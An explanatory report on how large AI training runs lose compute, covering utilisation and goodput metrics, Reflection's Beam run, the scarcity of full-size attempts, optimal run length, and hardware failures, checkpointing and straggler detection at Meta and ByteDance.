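# Why the largest AI training runs go wrong, and how much compute the errors cost

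## What a training run is and how its efficiency is measured

A training run is the computation that turns a neural network with random parameters into a usable AI model. Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network's output is good. Training the largest language models uses thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. OpenAI says it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, its largest run so far, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

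Runs of this size can crash, run far below the speed of the hardware, or finish on schedule but produce a weaker model than the money should have bought. Estimating how much compute these problems waste requires measuring how much computation the model needed, how much the chips delivered, and how good the resulting model is.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A model processes most of its training text during pretraining. Software splits text and code into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position the model predicts the next one. The loss measures the error of these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 if that probability was one half, 2 if it was one quarter, and almost 0 if it was close to one. Engineers track the average loss over a large amount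 of text, which falls quickly at first and then very slowly. A sudden rise is called a loss spike, and the loss may or may not recover from it.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a piece of software. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model grades each rollout, and training makes the behaviour that earned good grades more likely.

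Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) details both training stages for Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). Pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs and covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The main reinforcement learning run then took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs of the same type and produced more than 100 million rollouts. About 80% of the hardware in that run generated rollouts, and the rest updated the model.

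### One step, thousands of chips

Pretraining repeats a single cycle, called a step. In the forward pass, the chips compute the model's predictions for a batch of text and the loss on those predictions. In the backward pass, they work backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. These slopes make up the gradient, which an update rule called the optimiser uses to shift every parameter a little. Reflection's figures imply batches of about 50 million tokens and about 473,000 steps, at around three seconds each.

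Beam could not be trained on a single chip. Its full training state takes up 7.7 terabytes, while a GPU of its generation has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, so storing the state takes at least 27 chips. A single GB300 working at Beam's average per-chip rate would also need about 260 years to finish the training.

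Engineers split the work of training among many chips. In data parallelism, groups of chips each process their own share of the batch with the same parameters, then add up their gradients so that every group makes the same update. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the network and pass results along. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the calculations within a single layer. Large runs combine these methods, all of which require chips to exchange results many times within a step. An exchange cannot finish until every chip involved has sent its results, so the slowest chip, called a straggler, holds up the rest.

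This could get worse as the number of chips grows. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of delaying any given step. On a server with eight chips, fewer than one step in a thousand would be slow. On 6,144 chips, 46% of steps would be slow, and on 100,000 chips, nearly every step would be.

Real stragglers are less random than that. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 pretraining jobs that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ran on at least 128 GPUs each in early 2024. They simulated how long each job would have taken if equivalent operations had taken equal time, and compared that with the actual time. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45% of their resources. The slowdown did not grow with the size of the job, and faulty machines explained little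 of it. The usual causes were software that divided layers or texts unevenly among the chips, and automatic memory clean-up that paused different chips at different moments. In a test in *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025), one particular GPU was the slowest in 98% of iterations. Much of the waiting therefore comes from persistent problems that can be fixed. Reflection, for instance, turned off automatic memory clean-up and had all chips do it together every 50 steps.

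Some methods let the fast chips continue without waiting for the slow ones, but they change the updates that the model receives. Lin and colleagues note that companies mostly avoid these methods for fear of a less accurate model. Reinforcement learning requires less synchronization because one rollout need not wait for another, but the chips that update the model still work in step.

The same coupling means that one failed chip can halt the entire job. The run can then resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. A checkpoint has to contain more than the parameters. The AIH Training Team's *MoFa* (2025) also lists the optimiser's internal values and the seeds of the random number generators, and Reflection saved the position in the training data too. Beam's pretraining saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 12 minutes of training. After an interruption, the chips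 must redo all the work done since the last checkpoint.

### How much arithmetic a model needs

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed.) Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the chip adds the product to a running total. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the forward pass. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size, one to get the gradient for the parameters and one to hand the gradient on to the layer before, which makes 4 more. The online textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* works through the derivation and arrives at the standard rule:

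$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters used to process each token. In many current models, $N$ is much smaller than the total number of parameters. Beam, for example, is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks (in Beam, 8 of 256 in most layers). It has 501.3 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion are active for each token, so using the total in the formula would overstate the compute 21-fold.

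The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares tokens directly with one another. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model puts this extra compute at $T/8d$ of the rest, where $T$ is the length of the text and $d$ is the width of the network, so it matters for very long texts. It added about 2% in Beam's pretraining, where most attention layers look back only 512 tokens and documents packed into the same sequence do not interact.

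In reinforcement learning, the $6ND$ rule covers only the training part. The model also generates many tokens before it trains on any, and this compute has to be counted separately. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about $2N$ FLOP.

### How much the chips deliver

Manufacturers quote a peak speed for each chip, and no training run comes near it. Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, measures the distance. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, spread over a whole cluster, it is

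$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP/s per chip}}$$

The numerator includes only arithmetic that the model requires. If the chips calculate something twice to save memory, the second time earns no credit.

The *Guide* advises engineers to aim for an MFU above 40% and to look for a fault below 30%. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on NVIDIA's older H100 chips, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses for its cost estimates. Beam reached only 21% when running steadily, which would call for an investigation under the *Guide*'s rule, but the comparison is unfair because Beam is a sparse model, with 21 parameters in storage for each one in use. Patel's notes, which draw on a lecture by the engineer Horace He, help to explain why sparse models have lower MFU. In the most common way of splitting a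 model across chips, the time for arithmetic depends on the *active* parameters and shrinks as a company adds chips, while the time for communication depends on the *total* parameters and does not shrink. Past some number of chips, communication takes longer than arithmetic, so the chips sit idle and MFU drops. A sparse model reaches that point sooner than a model like Llama 3.1, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Companies accept the lower MFU because a sparse model usually needs less arithmetic to reach the same loss.

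MFU measures how well the chips are used only while they are training. Goodput is the share of a run's wall-clock time spent on training steps that end up in the final model. Some companies report it as the effective training time ratio. Time spent noticing a failure, restarting, loading a checkpoint and repeating lost steps lowers goodput. Beam's goodput was 77.0% over all of pretraining and 92.3% over the last fifth of the steps, after Reflection's engineers had relaunched the job with a set of fixes.

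After each restart, Beam took most of an hour to return to full speed. The slow steps still contributed to the final model, so Reflection counted them against MFU rather than goodput. They lower the average MFU from 21% to 18%. Multiplying goodput by the full-speed figure of 21% would therefore overstate the run's work by about a sixth.

### How good a model comes out

A cluster can run at high MFU and perfect goodput and still produce a poor model, because neither measure depends on the quality of the training method. Effective compute, the amount of compute a reference method would have needed to reach the same model quality, does depend on it. The compute multiplier is the ratio of effective compute to the compute actually used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function $f(C)$ such that a new method using $C/f(C)$ FLOP performs as well as the old method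 using $C$. If the old method needs $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs $10^{24}$, the multiplier is 1.5.

The multiplier is written as a function of $C$ because it can change with scale. A method with a 50% advantage in a small experiment may have a larger advantage, or none, in a large one. Estimates of the multiplier are also noisy. Reflection made its estimates by comparing each trial run with a curve fitted to its standard recipe, and found that it could not trust differences of less than 5%.

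All of this fits into two lines:

$$\text{useful FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{time} \times \text{goodput}$$

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{useful FLOP} \times \text{compute multiplier}$$

Because the factors multiply, small shortfalls compound into a large one. A run that falls 10% short on each of MFU, goodput and the multiplier loses 27% of its effective compute.

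### Beam's compute, counted twice

The useful FLOP that the hardware delivers should equal the FLOP that the model needs. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, writes the two as one equation, with throughput multiplied by time on one side and $6ND$ on the other. Beam is a chance to test it. From the model's side:

$$6 \times (23.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (23.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

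From the hardware's side, Reflection takes 2,250 TFLOP/s ($2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second) as the peak of each chip, and 21.9 days is 1.89 million seconds:

$$6{,}144 \times (2.25 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.18 \times (1.89 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.77 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The results differ by about 8%, which is close for this kind of estimate but too large to come from rounding the MFU. One likely reason is that Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. Using the remaining 20.2 days in the formula gives a hardware count of $3.34 \times 10^{24}$, which removes the gap. This explanation is a guess, because Reflection's own table gives the 77% for the full 21.9 days.

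At peak speed without a pause, the same chips would have performed $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in that time. Training the model used about an eighth of that. Most of the rest was lost because chips normally run real workloads below the peak speed on their data sheets, and no company could have recovered all of it. The avoidable loss was smaller. If Beam had run from the start at the 92.3% goodput it reached later, pretraining would have taken about a sixth less time.

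Beam is a large run for an open model but small compared with the largest runs. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 150 times Beam's pretraining, and lists it as the largest known run. This figure is best treated as a lower bound on the largest run, because companies seldom publish compute figures for their newest models and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year.

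### What people mean by a failed run

People use the word "failure" for quite different events. Sometimes they mean that the run stopped. This lowers goodput, but the run usually resumes from a checkpoint without further harm. Beam's pretraining, for example, recovered from 103 interruptions. A run fails in the full sense if the company abandons it or has to restart it from the first step.

Sometimes a run is merely slow. The chips wait for stragglers or for the network, MFU falls, and the company gets its model late or trains it on fewer tokens than planned. An inefficient run is one that finishes but needs clearly more compute than a well-executed one, even if the model itself is perfectly good.

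Sometimes a training run completes every step but produces a weak model. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025 to wide disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. That is an outsider's belief, and even if he is right, it doesn't establish whether something went wrong in the run or OpenAI had expected too much of a bigger model.

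Weak models are also the hardest of these problems to catch early. A stalled job sets off an alarm within minutes, and a drop in MFU appears on a chart the same day. But a company can't tell that a loss is slightly too high unless it has worked out beforehand what the loss should be. Reflection predicted Beam's loss from a series of smaller runs of increasing size, and the actual loss matched the prediction.

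## Why a company gets only a few full-size attempts

Reflection had one full-size pretraining run to check its loss prediction against, and companies with far larger clusters do not get many more. Teams do a few big pretraining runs a year and have to fit their improvements into those, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a guide that draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at AI companies.

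A run is full-size if it uses about as much compute as its company can devote to one model at the time. A company can do many smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and a company with one million could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a run that size is now far below full size.

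### What one run costs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, with data up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive known run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4 did. The highest known cost has therefore roughly doubled every year, and undisclosed runs may have cost more.

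OpenAI could have afforded more attempts. It spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, enough for a dozen runs at $390 million each. Time is a tighter limit than money. A cluster that went straight from one 90- to 165-day run into the next would finish two to four a year, with no time for tests or repairs. A company can spread a run over several sites, but this is less efficient, according to Transformer, so spare chips elsewhere do not fully make up for a busy main cluster.

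Buying more chips does not add many full-size attempts either, because companies use the chips to make the next run bigger. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would occupy around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, and called this "pretty irresponsible". By the end of that year, the same run would have needed only about a seventh of OpenAI's larger fleet. But the compute in frontier training runs doubles every 5.2 months, so a company that keeps up with this trend and starts a run every five months has to roughly double the size each time.

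### What else the chips are for

While a chip is being used for a training run, it can't be used to serve customers or test new methods. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and half for inference (running finished models for users). Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference.

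Anthropic has faced this conflict acutely. Its service ran short of capacity when European and American working hours overlapped, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). The company made use in those hours count more heavily against subscribers' limits, and in May 2026 it arranged to rent capacity from xAI. Yet *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. A bigger training run would therefore have had to take compute from customers, whose use was already restricted, or from other research.

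Final training runs take up a small share of spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax, or 12.2% without MiniMax's video models. The final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

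The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models the companies never release. A failed full-size run would therefore be part of the other 90% of OpenAI's spending. The split shows that companies spend heavily on preparation, but not how many full-size attempts they made.

OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks the model very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT had taken more than its predecessor. New methods of post-training (the training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) had reduced the need for pretraining compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimate as much as tenfold at equal performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind.

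This explains how a smaller run could produce a better model, but not why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and perhaps the training data. Larger models make post-training experiments slower and more expensive, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, but OpenAI's spending is consistent with it. Its spending on research compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. Epoch AI also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6, and OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as its largest yet.

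### The best length of a run

Longer runs leave room for fewer attempts, so the number of attempts depends partly on how long a run should last. If a company needs a model by a certain date, starting earlier gives it more days of training but commits it to older chips and an older method. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a run should last given this tradeoff.

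Assume that the company keeps the same hardware and method throughout the run, and that the effective compute it could get per day grows at a continuous rate $g$ for as long as it waits. A run that starts $T$ years before the deadline gets only a fraction $e^{-gT}$ of the daily effective compute available at the deadline, but gets it for $T$ years. Its total is therefore proportional to

$$E(T) = T\,e^{-gT}$$

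The slope of this curve is

$$\frac{dE}{dT} = (1 - gT)\,e^{-gT}$$

which is zero at $T = 1/g$. Starting a day earlier adds a fraction $1/T$ to the length of the run and takes a fraction $g$ off the value of every day in it, and at the best length the two cancel.

If effective compute per day grows 3.8-fold a year, then $g = \ln 3.8 \approx 1.33$ and the best length is 0.75 years, or nine months. Epoch AI estimates from its own measurements that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year and cheaper hardware by 1.35. Together these give about fourfold growth and a best length of 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI has since estimated that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, which would shorten the best length to eight months.

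The best length for a training run depends heavily on what a company gains by waiting. Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues found a best length of 3.6 years if only hardware improves, 1.2 years if algorithms improve too, and 6.5 months if budgets also rise. In a version they added in May 2026, the company spends its growing budget on extra chips during the run, which raises the best length to 10.2 months. Epoch AI leaves rising budgets out of its main estimate because it believes companies can add chips partway through a run.

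If they cannot, the limit is much tighter. Training compute grows fivefold a year. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, so compute per day grows about 3.6-fold. Better algorithms contribute another factor of 3, which brings total growth to nearly 11-fold a year and reduces the best run length to only five months.

The curve is also quite flat near its peak. For growth of 3.8-fold a year, the formula gives:

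| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum | Runs per year on one cluster, back to back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 27% | 12 |
| 3 months | 65% | 4 |
| 6 months | 93% | 2 |
| 9 months | 100% | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 95% | 1 |

A company that trains for six months instead of nine loses only 7% of the effective compute and gets its results sooner, so they are less often out of date. Training for three months loses about a third but leaves time for four attempts a year. The formula counts only the compute in one model, not what the company learns between runs, so the best run length over several years is probably below nine months.

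### How long runs last in practice

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 frontier language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would last about seven and a half months at the end of 2026 and would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. The confidence interval for reaching the limit runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

The run lengths that companies have published are much shorter. Beam's 22 days of pretraining are typical of open models. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days on up to 512 GPUs, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of pretraining on a cluster of 504. All of these runs are far below frontier scale. According to the blogger alby13 (2026), Elon Musk said that pretraining a much larger model, with 10 trillion parameters, takes about two months on Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis. GPT-4.5's training run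 in 2024 was the longest of the group, at an estimated three to five and a half months. Frontier runs therefore look more likely to last two to five months than seven, but the companies with the largest clusters have not published the lengths of their newest runs.

Few developers seem to choose a run's length with a formula like this one. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, from a 2023 research programme with Epoch AI, tested the theory on 95 runs. The longest lasted six months. The average run used a GPU model that was two and a half years old and cost about twice as much per operation as the best available. Longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones. People at EleutherAI said that researchers do not plan this way because new chips arrive in unpredictable jumps.

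That is good evidence against the theory as a description of how researchers behave, but weaker evidence about the largest companies today. The pattern held when the analysis included only large runs, but the cutoff for "large" was $10^{20}$ FLOP, about 33,000 times less than Beam's pretraining used. The theory can also still give an upper limit on training time, because a company in a hurry has reason to train for less than nine months and hardly any reason to train for longer.

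### What a company can learn from one attempt

With so few runs, it is hard to find out why one went badly. Suppose that in one run a company moves to new chips, triples the size of its model and adopts a new optimiser, and the loss ends up higher than predicted. Any of these changes could be responsible, alone or in combination.

The company could repeat the run three times and undo one change each time. At GPT-4.5's estimated cost and length, the three runs would cost about $1.2 billion and take 9 to 16 months on a single cluster. Testing every combination of the three changes would take seven extra runs. Full-size runs grow about fivefold a year, so by the time the company had its answer, the model it tested would be well below full size.

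Companies could learn from each run more easily if they changed only one thing at a time, but this would delay improvements. If five new methods each raise effective compute by 10%, using them all at once raises it by 61%. Adding one per run would take five runs, so a company that does a few runs a year would have a worse model than necessary for well over a year. It would also still need to separate real effects from chance, which was hard for effects smaller than 5% even in Reflection's small trial runs.

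A company can run many cheap experiments on small models, which partly makes up for having few full-size attempts, though some methods that help a small model hurt a large one. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said on a podcast that companies want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to the large run, according to Transformer. This may help explain why they spend so heavily on experiments.

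### Ways around the limit

A run can survive many faults, because engineers can resume it from a checkpoint. In *From Detection to Recovery*, loading the saved state took 33 minutes on average. Readers of *The longest training run* objected that a company can also upgrade its hardware or training method at a checkpoint. People at EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI changed hardware partway through GPT-4's training.

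A crash seldom uses up an attempt, but a design mistake can. When engineers resume a run, they can change the size of the updates or the remaining training data. They cannot easily change the basic structure of the network, and the saved parameters already carry the effects of all earlier data. To undo a mistake, they have to return to a checkpoint saved before it happened, or start again if it was there from the first step.

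Companies could also make runs much shorter. Lockwood (2026) argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that this has already happened, citing data from a couple of dozen production runs that suggest companies now prefer to train for hours or days rather than weeks or months. Lockwood supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft and now works for the infrastructure company VAST. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs would take about three days on 100,000, at the same cost, if the work divided perfectly. Engineers would not have to watch the run around the clock for weeks, and they would find out much sooner if the model was no good.

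Lockwood describes the models in these runs as moderately sized and says the talk is partly extrapolation and opinion. Completing GPT-4.5's training run in three days would take an estimated 2.6 million H100s, even with no loss of efficiency, while Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Short runs are valuable because they let a company try more models of moderate size, but they do not give it more attempts at the largest model it could build.

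Reinforcement learning does more to ease the limit on full-size attempts, because a company can extend a run for another week or stop and release what it has. Reflection found that Beam kept improving as it spent more compute on reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau after four weeks. Interconnects likewise describes improvements in post-training as largely continuous.

Even in post-training, experiments on the largest model are scarce. Interconnects gives the example of Tülu 3, a project at the research institute Ai2 that evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints over four to five months. At least 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, about 19% used one with 70 billion, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. In that project, results from small models carried over well to large ones, so the team could manage with few large tests.

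A company that extends reinforcement learning also keeps the same pretrained model, and any weaknesses it has, for longer. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from post-training.

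## Hardware breakdowns and the time they cost

Broken hardware is the most common reason for a long run to stop. When Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU faults alone accounted for 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions.

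Software handled almost all of the run's interruptions, only three needed significant intervention by staff, and more than 90% of the time went into useful training. On 100,000 chips, the same faults waste much more time because they happen more often and each one takes longer to recover from.

### One interruption from start to finish

When a GPU fails in the middle of a training step, the others finish their share of the arithmetic but get stuck exchanging results, because one GPU is missing. Some faults produce an error message within seconds. Others produce none, and the run stays frozen until the communication software times out. NCCL, the NVIDIA library that usually handles these exchanges, waits ten minutes by default. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *FFTrainer* that a shorter limit would cause needless restarts when a healthy GPU is merely late.

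The software then shuts down the training program on every chip, including the healthy ones, because NCCL fixes the list of participants when a job starts. Next, it has to replace the broken server. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed the steps of a restart at Meta. Replacing the server took up to five minutes if the job returned all its GPUs to the company's pool and requested a new set. A new server may also have to download and install the training software, which takes several more minutes.

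The chips then rebuild their connections to one another. With Meta's own version of NCCL, this took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Each chip loads its part of the last checkpoint, and training resumes. The first step is slow because the software has to compile code and fetch the first batches of data. At Meta, that step could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one.

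After a hardware failure, the chips repeat the steps they had completed since the last checkpoint. A failure falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so a run that saves one every 30 minutes repeats an average of 15 minutes of work per failure.

After a lot of optimisation, Meta cut the restart itself to about 10 minutes on roughly 100,000 GPUs. The timings of individual steps are noisy because it was impractical for Meta to repeat experiments of this size.

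### Why larger clusters fail more often

Let $\lambda$ be the average rate at which one chip, together with its share of the server and network, breaks down. The chance that it survives for a time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A synchronised run keeps going only if all $N$ chips survive. If they fail independently, the chance of that is

$$\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^N = e^{-N\lambda t}$$

This is the survival curve of a single machine with failure rate $N\lambda$, so the mean time between failures is

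$$M = \frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

Doubling the number of chips halves it.

The 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training averaged one every 3.1 hours. The often-quoted figure of 2.78 hours includes planned interruptions. A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same reliability would be interrupted about every 30 minutes, even though each chip would cause an interruption only once in almost six years.

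Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues tested the rule in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), using 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 older A100 GPUs. For jobs on more than 32 GPUs, up to the largest at about 4,000, the time between failures fell roughly as the rule predicts. The researchers project a failure every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072.

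The study's mean of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which *TrainMover* (2024) repeats, does not fit this pattern. At the failure rate behind the projections, jobs of that size would average 29 hours between failures, and the average would fall to 7.9 hours only at about 3,700 GPUs. The projections are safer to use.

Reliability also differs a good deal between clusters. The table shows four sets of Meta's figures in a common unit, assuming eight GPUs per server. The definitions of a failure differ slightly between the sets.

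| System | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 pretraining, 16,384 GPUs | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Later pretraining job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Larger research cluster, 16,000 GPUs | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Smaller research cluster, 8,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 49 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. That rate matches the worst cluster in the table and is almost three times that of the 32,000-GPU job in their own paper. They attribute the figure to production data but do not explain the difference.

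The rate can also change over time within a single cluster. On the larger research cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day over a year, as network links on a few servers went bad and engineers fixed a driver bug. Some servers fail repeatedly but pass routine health checks. Kokolis and colleagues found 24 of these "lemon nodes" on that cluster, which made up 1.2% of its servers but affected 13% of daily jobs. After Meta began detecting and removing such servers on both clusters, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. A company therefore has some control over $\lambda$, and a well-kept cluster of 100,000 chips may fail less often than a simple extrapolation suggests.

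### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints leave less work to repeat after a failure, but each save takes time. Let $c$ be the time for which a save pauses training, $\tau$ the time between saves, $M$ the mean time between failures and $R$ the time a restart takes. The share of time lost is approximately

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the repeated work, half an interval for each failure, and the third is the restarts. To find the best interval, set the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero:

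$$-\frac{c}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \sqrt{2cM}$$

Engineers call this the Young–Daly interval. At this interval, the run spends as much time saving as repeating work. The interval doesn't depend on the restart time $R$, so a company with slow restarts gains nothing by saving more often.

Suppose a save takes 30 seconds and a restart 10 minutes, and the chips are as reliable as those that trained Llama 3:

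| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best time between checkpoints | 13.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Lost to saving | 4% | 9% |
| Lost to repeated steps | 4% | 9% |
| Lost to restarts | 5% | 33% |
| Total loss | 13% | 51% |

The result for 100,000 chips is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that recovering from a failure takes a small part of the time between failures, and here it takes about 13 of every 30 minutes. A slightly different formula from Kokolis and colleagues gives losses of 12% on 16,384 chips and 47% on 100,000. The estimate also assumes that chips can fail during a restart. If they fail only while training, the average time between failures is 40 minutes instead of 30, and the loss on 100,000 chips falls to about 38%. The same change affects the loss on 16,384 chips by only one percentage point.

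Under any of these assumptions, restarts are the largest source of lost time on the bigger cluster. The simple formula gives a total loss of 51%, which would fall to 33% if checkpoints took no time and no work had to be repeated, and to 21% if a restart took one minute instead of ten.

Meta's results at the smaller sizes are somewhat better than the example. Llama 3 lost less than 10% of its time, and the later job on 32,000 GPUs lost 3% to 5%. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a conventional run would stall for 10 of every 18 minutes, a goodput of 44%. The real figure could be lower, because the estimate omits repeated steps, or higher, because it assumes the pessimistic rate of one failure every 18 minutes. With a failure every 30 minutes, the same calculation gives 67%.

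### Slow chips and silent hangs

Some faulty chips, called stragglers, keep working but run slowly. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mycroft*, trace how the delay from a straggler spreads. When four chips pass data around a ring, a late first chip delays the second, then the third, then the fourth. Other groups of chips need the ring's results, so the delay can reach the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

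This makes the slow chip hard to find, because the whole cluster appears slow. Healthy chips spend longer in the exchanges because they reach them early and have to wait for the slow one, so Meta's software looks for the chips with the shortest communication times.

The speed of healthy chips can vary with the weather, so a straggler is not necessarily broken. During Llama 3's pretraining, throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips adjusted their speed in the midday heat.

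A hang is worse, because training stops until a person or a monitoring system detects it. Deng and colleagues describe a case at ByteDance in which one GPU became defective and every process froze almost at once, with no error message on any machine. The job ended only when NCCL's ten-minute limit ran out. Engineers could not identify the faulty machine from the records, and they reproduced the problem only after running a small training job on several machines for more than six hours.

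Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for ten minutes wastes about 16,700 GPU-hours, worth $25,000 to $50,000 at the prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5. Better monitoring can prevent most of this loss. ByteDance's Mycroft tracks each piece of data's progress through an exchange. It detected problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identified the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60%. Meta's tool maps which chips are waiting for which others and traces the delay to the chip causing it. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

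### ByteDance's approach: remove first, diagnose later

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that manages the company's training jobs. It reached a goodput of up to 97% in a three-month pretraining job on 9,600 GPUs, compared with Beam's 77%.

The paper also reports that the 778,135 training jobs run across ByteDance's whole platform over three months had 38,236 failures with a clear error and 5,948 without one. For the 9,600-GPU job alone, it lists 175 incidents, 20 of which were changes that staff made to the code or data. If goodput averaged close to 97%, that job lost about 65 hours, or 22 minutes per incident.

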